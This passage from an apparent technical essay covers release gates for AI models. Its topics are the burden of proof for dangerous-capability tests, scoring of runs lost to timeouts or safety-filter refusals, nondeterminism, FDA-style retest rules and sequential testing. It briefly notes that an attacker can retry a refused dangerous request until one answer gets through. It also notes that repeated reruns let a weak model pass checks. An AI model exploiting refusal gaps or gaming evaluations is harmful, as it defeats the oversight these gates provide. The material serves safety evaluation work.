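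Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, asks what evidence would persuade people to accept a very costly measure, such as pausing development. On a biology test from the UK government's AI institute, models did as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look up anything online. This result does not show that a model can help a beginner make a weapon. A model may know the facts but be unable to work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong, or be able to advise an expert but not a beginner who does not know what to ask. A high score therefore does not settle whether a model is dangerous, although a low score suggests that it is safe.

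Righetti proposes designing a test in advance that would convince nearly everyone. In the trial, non-experts would each get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have AI mentors, and the other half would have only the internet. The reason for such a high standard is partly political. Righetti quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

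Politicians have used a similar argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites California members of Congress and the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, who objected to an AI safety bill, SB 1047, because it targeted future harms that nobody had yet observed. Newsom vetoed the bill.

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) object that this reverses the normal rule for dangerous industries. They criticise AI companies' safety policies for presuming that a model is safe until auditors find a dangerous capability. If the danger is human extinction, they argue, waiting for the risk to materialise before acting cannot work. They also doubt that tests could cover everything, since people keep discovering new abilities in models that millions already use. Above a certain amount of computing power, they would forbid development unless the company can show that the risk is acceptably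 low. The company might do this by showing that it understands how the model reaches its conclusions, or that getting past the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

Miotti and Wasil admit that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", so in practice their rule would for now ban the models it covers. They can accept that, since they also propose a ban on private development above a higher limit of computing power. For someone who thinks these models have large benefits, the effective ban is a strong objection to the rule.

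Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) tried to make the demand more concrete in *Affirmative safety*. Regulators would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Their illustrative limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. They also concede that some methods for producing such evidence are at a very early stage.

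The formula shows how far an ordinary evaluation falls short of that limit. When a model passes a check that catches 80% of defects, the chance that it has a defect can fall about fivefold. To reach 1 in 100,000, the developer would need good grounds for thinking that the chance was only 1 in 20,000 before the check. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Blocking a release because a pass is missing may therefore seem pointless.

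A reply to Wasil's *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023) suggests speaking of a burden of evidence instead. A developer could meet it by showing, for instance, that it had put a stated amount of effort into attacking its own model and had found no problems. A deployment gate can apply this standard by requiring the results of certain tests, whether or not they prove the model safe. A developer that doesn't produce those results has not met the burden.

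Another reply to the same post warns that very strict rules could keep a responsible developer from being first and leave the field to a less responsible one. One developer has since written a similar worry into its safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company committed to making an "affirmative case" for models above a certain level of skill at AI research, but the safeguards it requires depend partly on whether a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones. The review also found little justification for the claim that those safeguards would be sufficient. The race argument deserves weight when a rival is close behind and the delay is long, but it does little to excuse a developer that will not wait two days for a crashed evaluation.

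Righetti's position also supports failing open less than it might seem to. If only a low score reassures people, a developer with a missing score lacks that reassurance. Righetti sets a high standard of proof for measures as drastic as pausing development or locking down weights. Holding one release until a test has run is far less drastic, so weaker evidence should be enough to justify it.

Some of Righetti's readers thought the standard was too high even for drastic measures. One pointed out that a beginner's lack of laboratory experience offers little protection, because many people have worked in a laboratory and could teach the manual skills, perhaps without knowing what they were for. Another asked for several levels of test, each for a different degree of danger. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 is closer to the second suggestion, since it counted a high score on virology questions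 as evidence of danger without a trial on Righetti's scale.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The cost comparison works best for ordinary quality checks on a model that the developer can withdraw, because the team has seen similar defects before and can roughly estimate their cost. Every part of the comparison is harder for dangerous-capability evaluations.

If H has no upper limit, the formula stops being useful, because any chance of a defect, however small, justifies any delay. No check reduces q to zero, so the developer could never release anything, even a model that had passed. A very large but finite H is hardly easier to handle. Suppose the harm is $1 trillion, with the same check and the same $50,000 delay. Waiting saves $800,000 if q is one in a million, so the team should wait, but only $8,000 if q is one in 100 million, so the team should release. No developer can tell those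 two probabilities apart. A fixed limit on the probability, as Wasil and colleagues propose, avoids putting a dollar value on catastrophe, but the developer still has to estimate the probability.

The comparison also goes wrong when whoever makes it does not bear all of the harm. Suppose the developer would bear only $1 million of the $5 million, and the rest would fall on users and strangers. After the crash, waiting saves society $192,000 but saves the developer about $38,000, which is less than its $50,000 cost of delay. The developer would release, and would be right about its own costs. Outsiders can bear part of D too, since users go without the model's benefits. But the developer feels much of the delay in lost sales and idle staff, while strangers may never learn which release harmed them. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls for government bodies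 or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate these risks properly. On this argument, someone who does not profit from the launch should have a say in estimating H.

The greatest weakness is q. A team that has shipped hundreds of updates can count how many were bad, but no such record exists for a capability that no earlier model had. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus in the field and attribute this to the speed of technical change.

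Uncertainty about q can easily decide the result. With the original figures, waiting is worth $4,000 if q is 0.1% and $400,000 if q is 10%. If reasonable people on the team disagree by that much, the result will depend on whose estimate they use. After a crash, the people closest to the numbers are often the ones waiting to launch, and they can get the answer they want by choosing a low q that nobody can show is wrong. A team can reduce this problem by writing down what a missing result will mean for each check before the evaluation starts, when nobody yet knows which answer would be convenient.

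## How should an evaluation that ran only in part be counted?

A rule written in advance for missing results also has to cover an evaluation that completes most of its tasks but not all. Such a run produces a score, but the score depends on how the team handles the unfinished tasks.

### Three scores from one run

Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks. The model finishes 80 of them and solves 40, while the other 20 end without a usable answer. If the team counts the 20 as failures, the score is 40%. If it leaves them out, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If it counts them as successes, the score is 60%.

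The 40% and the 60% are bounds on the model's score on the whole test, whatever it would have done on the 20 lost tasks. In general, if a test has N tasks, of which the model solved k and left m unfinished, the full score lies between k/N and (k + m)/N. The 50% is a guess based on the assumption that the model would have solved the lost tasks at the same rate as the others.

Suppose a quality check requires at least 45%, and a dangerous-capability evaluation stops the release at 55% or more:

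| Unfinished tasks | Score | Quality check | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 40% | Blocks | Lets the model through |
| Left out | 50% | Lets the model through | Lets the model through |
| Counted as successes | 60% | Lets the model through | Blocks |

Counting unfinished tasks as failures has the same effect as recording a crashed run as 0. It is cautious on a quality check but lenient on a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a low score makes the model look safer.

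### When is a task unfinished?

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as extracting figures from company filings or animating a 3D character. Programs grade most of the files the AI agent produces. A file that is missing or in the wrong form scores 0, so an agent that runs out of time or refuses still gets a score.

On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a timeout, a format error or a refusal should usually count as an unfinished task, not as a failure. Someone who wants help with a weapon can wait another hour, repair a garbled file by hand or reword a request that the model refused. Counting these outcomes as failures is fair for a benchmark of useful work, since a client who needed a spreadsheet has nothing to use.

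Most of the benchmark's scoring programs also return 0 if one of the evaluators' own reference files is missing, which suits a leaderboard but not a test for dangerous capabilities.

If a task is so broken that no model could solve it, the team can repair or remove it. The team should make the same change for every model, for a reason unrelated to the candidate's performance.

### Why the lost tasks are rarely a random sample

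Leaving out unfinished tasks has little effect on the score if they resemble the finished ones, but they usually don't. Suppose the 80 finished tasks in the example were 60 short ones, of which the model solved 36, and 20 long ones, of which it solved 4. Suppose also that all 20 unfinished tasks are long. If the model solved one in five of those as well, it would score 44% on all 100 tasks, compared with 50% on the 80 finished ones.

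Time limits tend to remove hard tasks. Sun and colleagues stopped every run after five hours and graded whatever files the agent had produced by then. The limit cut off 3.1% of runs in the easiest group of tasks and 6.4% in the hardest. Across all groups, it cut off 3.8% of runs, which averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the rest. Leaving out so few runs would raise the overall average by only about half a point, but the distortion would be larger for a team that lost a fifth of its tasks.

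A tight limit can also make a model fail tasks it could otherwise complete. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the setup of the test machines can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands, used that study's method to set new limits on time, processing power and memory for version 4.0. The tasks are first run with far more resources than they should need, and then a limit is chosen that leaves the scores unchanged. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts than the previous version, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or runs that exceed the limit on output length. A team can test its own limits this way on a sample of tasks.

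Format errors are likely to affect new models most, because the team wrote its grading program with older models' answers in mind. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 and found that 10% came from output in the wrong format or place. A person can often settle such cases by reading the rejected files.

Refusals are the least random kind of missing result, because safety filters block tasks by subject. LatchBio, which tests models on biology tasks, ran Claude Fable 5.1 more than 10,000 times in September 2026. The model almost always refused tasks about pathogens but never those about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one benchmark it answered only 7 of 100 tasks, so the bounds on its score are 93 points apart. LatchBio found it hard to compare the model's scores with Claude Opus 5's, partly because the two had attempted problems of different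 difficulty, so it described individual tasks instead.

The harness also affected how often the model refused. On another benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, so their logs contain a partial attempt that an expert could judge.

A timeout often means that the model was struggling. A refusal by a filter is not evidence of that, and the model may be very good at the subject the filter blocks.

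### Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests a flagged request was either refused or sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how the evaluator accessed Fable 5.

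The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the harness noted the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Anyone who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. The evaluators separated the results:

- Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it handled alone.
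- The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8.
- The composite rate for all tasks was 22.0%, against 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Sun and colleagues list only the composite in their main table of results.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. The weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% is 22.0% only if the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. If they diverted 35%, the composite would be 21.0%. The article does not explain the difference.

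None of the three rates is Fable 5's own score on the full test. That score lies between about 15% and 50% if 35% of its results are missing, and between about 19% and 35% if 15% are missing. GPT-5.5's 24.0% is inside both ranges, so the test does not show which model is more capable.

The tasks that Fable 5 handled alone may have been fairly typical in difficulty, since the article gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 23.8% in that comparison, close to its overall rate. If so, the 22.8% is a reasonable measure of Fable 5 on subjects that its filters allow, but a poor one of its skill in biology. Both models' scores are also out of date. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard has Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 38.2%.

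The composite measures what customers get, so it suits a quality check on the finished product. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs the model's own answers, preferably without the filters. Anthropic made Mythos 5 from the same model without Fable 5's extra safeguards, but it was not public, so independent evaluators could not test it.

Other evaluators made different choices. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and published a blended score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI scored the model twice, once with the substitute's answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from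 second to 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

Publishing both scores is better because it shows readers how much the result depends on the refusals. UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, makes this easier by labelling a filter's refusal separately from a wrong answer.

### When the gate can decide

The gate can decide if both bounds fall on the same side of the threshold, because the unfinished tasks then cannot change the verdict. If the bounds fall on opposite sides, the result is inconclusive and the gate should hold. For a threshold T, the rule works as follows:

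| Bounds | Quality check | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| k/N is at least T | Pass | Block |
| (k + m)/N is below T | Block | Pass |
| T lies between them | Hold | Hold |

In the example, the danger threshold of 55% falls between the bounds of 40% and 60%, so the gate holds. The gate would have cleared the model if the threshold were 65% and blocked it if the threshold were 35%. The rule accounts only for unfinished tasks, so a score close to the threshold also needs a margin for chance differences between runs.

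Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to apply the rule to a real result. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, the model scored 85.02% with help from two older models. When Vals AI counted the 23 of 267 tasks that involved this help as failures, the score fell to 79.03%. Fable 5.1 solved 211 tasks alone, so its own score lies between 79.0% and 87.6%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved without help. A quality check that requires 75% from the model alone could pass it. One that requires 85% should hold the model back, even though the blended score is just high enough.

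Under this rule, losing a task can turn a block into a hold but never into a pass. If a team instead leaves unfinished tasks out, it can raise a quality score by losing tasks the model would fail, or lower a danger score by losing tasks the model would solve.

The team may not need to run all 20 tasks to resolve the hold in the example. Each failure lowers the upper bound by one percentage point, and each success raises the lower bound by one. After six failures the upper bound is 54%, so the model clears the gate. After fifteen successes the lower bound is 55%, so the gate blocks the model. The team can stop as soon as either happens, which will be by the twentieth task at the latest.

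If the tasks cannot run again, the worst case may seem too pessimistic. To reach 55%, the model would have to solve 15 of the 20 lost tasks, or 75%, after solving only half the others. That is unlikely if the lost tasks are long ones that timed out, and an authorised person could reasonably grant a waiver, a recorded decision to promote without the full result. It is much more likely if a filter refused the tasks because of their subject. The rule the team writes in advance should therefore list the causes that could justify a waiver.

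The gate also needs separate bounds for each kind of danger, because an average can hide a subject in which almost every result is missing. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its GPQA Diamond score by almost 38 points.

A change to the filters can also affect one kind of task much more than another. Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks, retested Fable 5 after Anthropic brought it back in July 2026 with added safeguards. The score fell by 2 points on software tasks that involve connecting systems, from 61.33% to 59.33%, and by more than 19 points on debugging tasks, from 69.67% to 50.33%. If a developer changes the filters after an evaluation, the team has to rerun the affected tasks before it can use the old bounds for the new version.

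## What should a gate do when repeated runs disagree?

An evaluation can finish every task and still not settle whether a model passes, because a second run might give a different score. Maiorano's three runs of GPT-5.2 fell on both sides of a 0.60 threshold for faithfulness. Their average, 0.601, passes, but the runs vary so much that a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true scores that fit the results) extends from about 0.54 to 0.66. The result is therefore inconclusive, whether the team uses the average or a single run.

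**Nondeterminism** is the general term for getting different results from the same model on the same test across repeated runs. More runs help with only some of its causes.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, which is called sampling. Sampling is the most obvious source of variation between runs.

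In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) ran five models 1,050 times each on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks. Mistral-Large-3 wrote an average of 561 tokens per run, with a standard deviation of 346. The steadiest model, Llama-4-Maverick, averaged 106 with a standard deviation of 20. Part of this spread comes from mixing three kinds of task. Large differences in the text need not affect a gate's decision, since every run in the paper's main comparison passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's response time averaged 2.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.8, so a tight time limit could turn some of its runs into missing results.

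Setting a model's "temperature" to zero switches off sampling, so the software always picks the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

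The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same request therefore gets slightly different rounding at busy and quiet times. Occasionally this changes which token is most likely, and all the later tokens can then differ.

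Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected their results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. A team can make this change on its own servers but not on another company's.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also change a model's answers. The effect is greatest in models that reason at length, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. Making a run fully repeatable by removing these rounding differences does not make it more accurate. If a model is almost undecided between a right and a wrong answer, a repeatable setup will give the same one every time, while users may get either.

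Grading models also add variation. The gate in Zhang's AgentDevel assumes that its grading model always gives the same verdict on the same input, or will do so with a fixed random seed. The Feynman experiment suggests that even temperature zero does not guarantee this on a shared server. A team can measure this variation by grading the same saved answers several times, since any disagreement must then come from the grader.

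A grader that makes mistakes also makes it harder to tell good models from bad ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. It will then pass a model that is right 90% of the time on 86.5% of runs, and one that is right 80% of the time on 78%. The measured gap is 8.5 points instead of 10, so the team needs more runs to detect it.

Averaging more runs does not remove the effect of a change in a tool or website. If a shopping site changes its layout on Tuesday, every run after that may fail, and averaging a hundred of those runs will only measure performance on the new layout more precisely. The same is true when a provider updates a hosted model or its filters. The team can test against a saved copy of the site, or run the old and new models side by side on the same day so that any change affects both.

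### How many runs does it take?

Suppose a sound model passes a test in 90% of runs and a defective one in 80%. A gate that requires at least nine passes in ten runs would block the sound model 26% of the time and let the defective one through 38% of the time.

To do better, the team first chooses the error rates it can accept, for example a 5% chance of blocking the sound model (a false alarm) and a 10% chance of passing the defective one (a miss). The standard formula for comparing a model with a fixed threshold is

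n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 101

The values 1.645 and 1.282 cut off the upper 5% and 10% of the standard normal distribution. After 101 runs, the gate blocks the model if it passed fewer than about 85% of them.

To find out whether the new model is worse than the old one, a team that has to measure both needs about 217 runs of each. Each measurement has some chance error, and the difference between the two includes both errors. Reusing saved runs of the old model halves the number of new runs needed, provided that the tools, grader and settings have not changed since.

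The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gap narrows. Telling 90% from 85% against a fixed threshold takes about 362 runs. With the imperfect grader described above, the original comparison takes about 165 runs instead of 101.

Whether a team can afford this depends on the task. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for each proposed release. In the paper's experiments, which used much shorter tasks, 100 runs cost about 29 cents on average.

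Repeating the same tasks also doesn't show how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen. Suppose a model always solves 85 of 100 questions and never solves the other 15. Ten runs would all give 85%, but another hundred questions of the same kind could easily give 80% or 90%. If the gate is supposed to judge a general skill, the team should spend part of its budget on new questions.

Noise causes particular trouble for a gate that looks at individual cases, as Zhang's does. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 cases, and the team runs it twice without changing it, about nine cases will go from pass to fail and about nine from fail to pass. The gate would count about nine regressions even though the agent is the same. Zhang prescribes no fixed limit on regressions, so a team could set one by first comparing the current version with itself.

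### Rerunning until the model passes

Rerunning the evaluation is the easiest response to a failed run, but it gives a bad model more chances to pass. If the model has a 30% chance of passing each independent run, its chance of passing at least once is 51% in two runs, 66% in three and 83% in five (1 − 0.7⁵). If a team accepts any pass in five runs, a gate that would have stopped 70% of such models stops only 17%.

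Five runs can be useful if the gate counts failures as well as passes. If it requires at least three passes out of five, the same bad model gets through 16% of the time, while a good model that passes 90% of single runs gets through 99% of the time.

Rerunning a check after a crash is different from rerunning it after a failing score, because a crash leaves no result to discard. Many pipelines have a single retry setting that covers both cases. A team should restrict it to runs that ended without a score, or an engineer may rerun failed checks without having decided to.

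### How US drug regulation handled the same problem

Drug makers test samples from every batch before they sell it, and their measurements also vary. A result outside the permitted range is called out of specification. In the early 1990s, the US government took the drug maker Barr Laboratories to court over its testing and manufacturing practices, including how it handled out-of-specification results.

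*United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc., et al*, an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, describes Barr's rule for chemical tests. If a laboratory investigation found no cause for a bad result, two more analysts tested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both new results and the average of all three were within the limits. With limits of 90% to 110% of the intended strength, a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass. The court rejected the rule, partly because the amount of retesting should depend on the history of the product and the batch.

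The court also rejected as extreme the government's position that one bad result nobody could explain away was enough to fail a batch. It wanted companies to investigate first, then retest enough to distinguish an anomaly from a reason to fail the batch. Testing also needed an end point set in advance.

Parts of the ruling went into the guide that government inspectors use for drug laboratories, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current advice in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which is not binding but explains how FDA reads the binding rules. It condemns "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failures. The company should set the maximum number of retests beforehand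 and not change it in response to the results.

What a retest can do depends on what the investigation found, and an AI developer could use much the same scheme:

| Finding | FDA's approach to a drug test | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A clear error in the laboratory | The retest replaces the first result, which stays on file | The harness used the wrong settings, so the team reruns the test and keeps the old log |
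| No cause found | Every result counts, including the failure | The team adds the planned number of runs and judges them all together |
| A real fault in the product | The company rejects the batch | The gate blocks the model |

An unexplained failure doesn't always require rejecting a batch. In FDA's example, the minimum is 90% and the first result is 89.5%. Seven retests then give between 98.8% and 99.1%, production records show nothing unusual, and the other tests agree with the retests. The company might reasonably release that batch after a full investigation.

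The guidance is strictest about averaging. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they are so far apart that the test itself may be unreliable. Because the average hides this difference, FDA does not allow a company to average a failure with later retests. It accepts an average as a single result if the written method called for one from the start, with a set number of measurements and a limit on how far apart they may be.

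Suppose an AI model's true score is 58, the threshold is 60, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The model passes a single run 20% of the time. If the team always averages three runs, it passes 7% of the time. If the team runs the test once and averages in two more runs only after a failure, it passes 23% of the time. Here the extra runs make the gate worse than a single run, because they can overturn a failure but not a lucky pass.

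BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) criticizes these rules, arguing that both the court and FDA misunderstood statistics. If a company sets its limits two standard deviations either side of the expected value, about 5% of results on good product will fall outside them. An average can also be within the limits when some of the individual measurements are not. The article objects to requiring an investigation before every retest, because laboratories under pressure learn to blame failures on their own errors. It also criticizes companies for concluding from the ruling that seven passes cancel one failure, since the right number depends on how variable the test is. The court had mentioned seven passes out of eight only as a possibility, in a footnote, and had warned against inflexible rules.

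For most AI evaluations, the critics are right about single failures. A model that should pass 90% of runs will fail one in ten, and investigating each failure would mostly find chance. The court similarly made an exception for tests that use living microbes, which vary far more than chemical ones, and let Barr retest and average the results as long as it did not disregard the first. But a team that accepts this argument has to commit to averaging before the first run.

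Sometimes the variation between runs is what a test needs to measure. The FDA does not allow averaging when a test checks whether every tablet contains the same dose, because a weak tablet does not help a patient who has taken a double-strength one. Safety behaviour can be similar. If a model's average refusal rate for a dangerous request is 90%, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer.

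### Twenty checks at once

A release usually depends on several evaluations. If a gate has 20 independent checks, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models, a sound model has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing them all, so the gate blocks it 64% of the time. Checks on one model often overlap, which reduces the problem, but a team with a long list of checks should still expect frequent false alarms.

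The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the checks, so that each has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. Bhardwaj uses a refinement called Holm-Bonferroni, which sorts the checks by p-value, the probability that a sound model would do at least this badly by chance. The check with the lowest p-value fails if that value is at most 0.05/20, the next fails if its value is at most 0.05/19, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% and detects slightly more real faults than equal division.

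Either correction makes the gate more likely to miss a defective model unless each check is run more times. With 101 runs per check and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, the chance of missing the defective model rises from 10% to about 34%. Bringing it back to 10% takes about 184 runs per check, which raises the total for all twenty checks from 2,020 runs to 3,680.

That trade may be worthwhile for quality checks, where a miss means somewhat worse answers. It is a bad trade for dangerous-capability evaluations if the team cannot do the extra runs, because the correction makes every alarm harder to trigger. A team could correct only the quality checks and accept that the dangerous-capability evaluations will sometimes hold a harmless model. It could also ask whoever controls the list of checks to remove those that have never affected a decision.

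### AgentAssay step by step

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay is free software that combines most of these ideas in one gate. It tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

The software runs an agent repeatedly on a scenario, marks each run as a pass or a failure, and calculates a 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true pass rate. The Wilson interval works better than the textbook formula when there are few runs. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

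In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The interval is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 90 passes in 100 runs, the lower end is about 83%, still below the threshold. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

A separate verdict covers regressions, where a new version is worse than the old one. The verdict is "fail" if the drop is larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter. It is "pass" if there is no clear drop and the test had enough runs to detect one. Anything else is inconclusive, so a team cannot get a pass by doing too few runs to notice a problem.

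Completing all 101 planned runs is unnecessary if the first 30 are enough to decide. AgentAssay therefore uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates a running total after each run. The total compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, for example a true pass rate of 90% and one of 80%.

With the error rates used above, the total starts at zero. Each pass lowers it by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693, so one failure cancels almost six passes. The test ends with a pass when the total reaches −2.25 and with a failure when it reaches 2.89. The test needs at least 20 runs to pass and at least five to fail.

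The test needs about 54 runs on average, according to the paper's formulas, if the true rate is either 90% or 80%. That is roughly half the fixed number. The paper gives 52 runs for 90% and 34 for 80%, but the 34 does not follow from its formula. It also gives 109 runs for the fixed-size test, but its formula produces about 190.

The team checks the result after every run and can stop early, but this differs from rerunning until the model passes because every run counts, the test can stop for a failure as well as a pass, and the team fixes the stopping points beforehand. An ordinary confidence interval does not have this protection, so a team that recalculates it after each run and stops as soon as the interval clears the threshold will pass too many bad models.

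The method works less well when a model's true rate falls between the two hypothesized rates. At a true rate of 85%, the test takes longer, about 78 runs on average, and the model passes about half the time. Some tests run much longer, so the team needs to set a maximum number of runs, after which the result is inconclusive.

AgentAssay combines the verdicts from all scenarios into one verdict for the suite. The suite fails if any scenario fails, and is inconclusive if none fail but at least one is inconclusive. The gate deploys the agent if the suite passes, blocks it if the suite fails, and sends it to manual review if the suite is inconclusive. The gate also sends the agent to manual review if the tests covered too little of what it can do, for example by leaving most of its tools unused.

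Bhardwaj's reason for manual review is that teams may want to accept an inconclusive result under human oversight instead of blocking every such release. The reviewer can order more runs or, if the team's rules allow it, grant a waiver. The software reports manual review to the pipeline as exit code 2, which most pipelines treat as a failure. A team can configure it as a warning instead, but the release could then go ahead before anyone has reviewed it.

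Manual review may be common. Suppose a suite has 20 independent scenarios and a good agent has a 90% chance of a clear pass on each. The agent will pass all 20 only 12% of the time. The recommended number of runs makes review even more likely. For everyday pipelines, Bhardwaj suggests at most 30 runs per scenario and considers that adequate for detecting drops of 15 points or more. But by the paper's formula, detecting a drop from 90% to 75% with the error rates above requires about 106 runs of each version. With 30 runs of each, the test would catch that drop slightly less than half the time. Read literally, the regression rule would not let any agent pass with so few runs, so every agent that did not fail would go to a reviewer.

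The experiments used five models, three scenarios and 7,605 runs, and cost $227 in total. In the main comparison, sequential testing needed 22 runs, compared with 100 for the fixed plan. The reduction was almost the same in all three scenarios.

The average of 22 runs is close to a best case. Every run in the comparison passed, so every test reached a pass in the minimum number of runs and the average has no spread. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. Bhardwaj also did not plant any defects, so the experiment could not show how often the gate catches one. Tests with deliberate regressions were still in preparation.

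AgentAssay can also summarise each run as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how much the run cost. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass rates detected none. Here too, nobody had introduced a known change, so we can't tell how many of these detections were false alarms. A claimed saving of 100% comes from reusing recorded runs, which cannot show how a new version behaves.

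AgentAssay is one author's report on their own tool. Its verdicts and sequential test use long-established statistics that are valid regardless of the paper's experiments. The size of the reported savings depends on those experiments, so a team should measure the savings on agents that sometimes fail.

### How large should the safety margin be?

A gate that requires only an observed score of 85% will pass about half of the models whose true rate is exactly 85%, and some whose true rate is lower. A safety margin is how far above the threshold the observed score must be. AgentAssay's interval creates one automatically, and the margin shrinks as the number of runs grows.

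The table shows what the 85% threshold then requires, and how often a sound model with a true rate of 90% would pass:

| Runs | Passes needed | Chance that the sound model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 (96%) | 11% |
| 100 | 92 (92%) | 32% |
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 56% |
| 500 | 441 (88.2%) | 92% |

In every row, a model with a true rate of 85% has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing. Protection against bad models is therefore similar throughout, and almost the only effect of having fewer runs is that good models fail more often.

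More runs can be cheaper than these delays. Suppose that holding a sound model costs $50,000, as in the earlier example of a crashed check. Out of 100 sound models, the gate would hold 68 after 100 runs each but only 8 after 500, which saves $3 million. At $5 to $15 per run, the 400 extra runs per model would cost $200,000 to $600,000 in total. A team could avoid most of that cost by starting with 100 runs and continuing only when the result is inconclusive, as long as it uses a sequential rule designed for this.

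A fixed margin, such as always requiring 90% when 85% would do, is easier to explain but ignores the number of runs. That margin is too small to rule out luck after 20 runs, and after 2,000 it blocks models that are clearly good enough. The team should also check whether the threshold already includes a margin, because two margins together can block nearly every model.

On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the upper end of the confidence interval has to be below the danger threshold. Even if a model gives no harmful answers in 30 runs, its true rate of harmful answers could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 runs with no harmful answers. At a rate of 1%, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, so the threshold has to reflect how many attempts an attacker could make.

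## What do other safety-critical industries do when a required check cannot be done?

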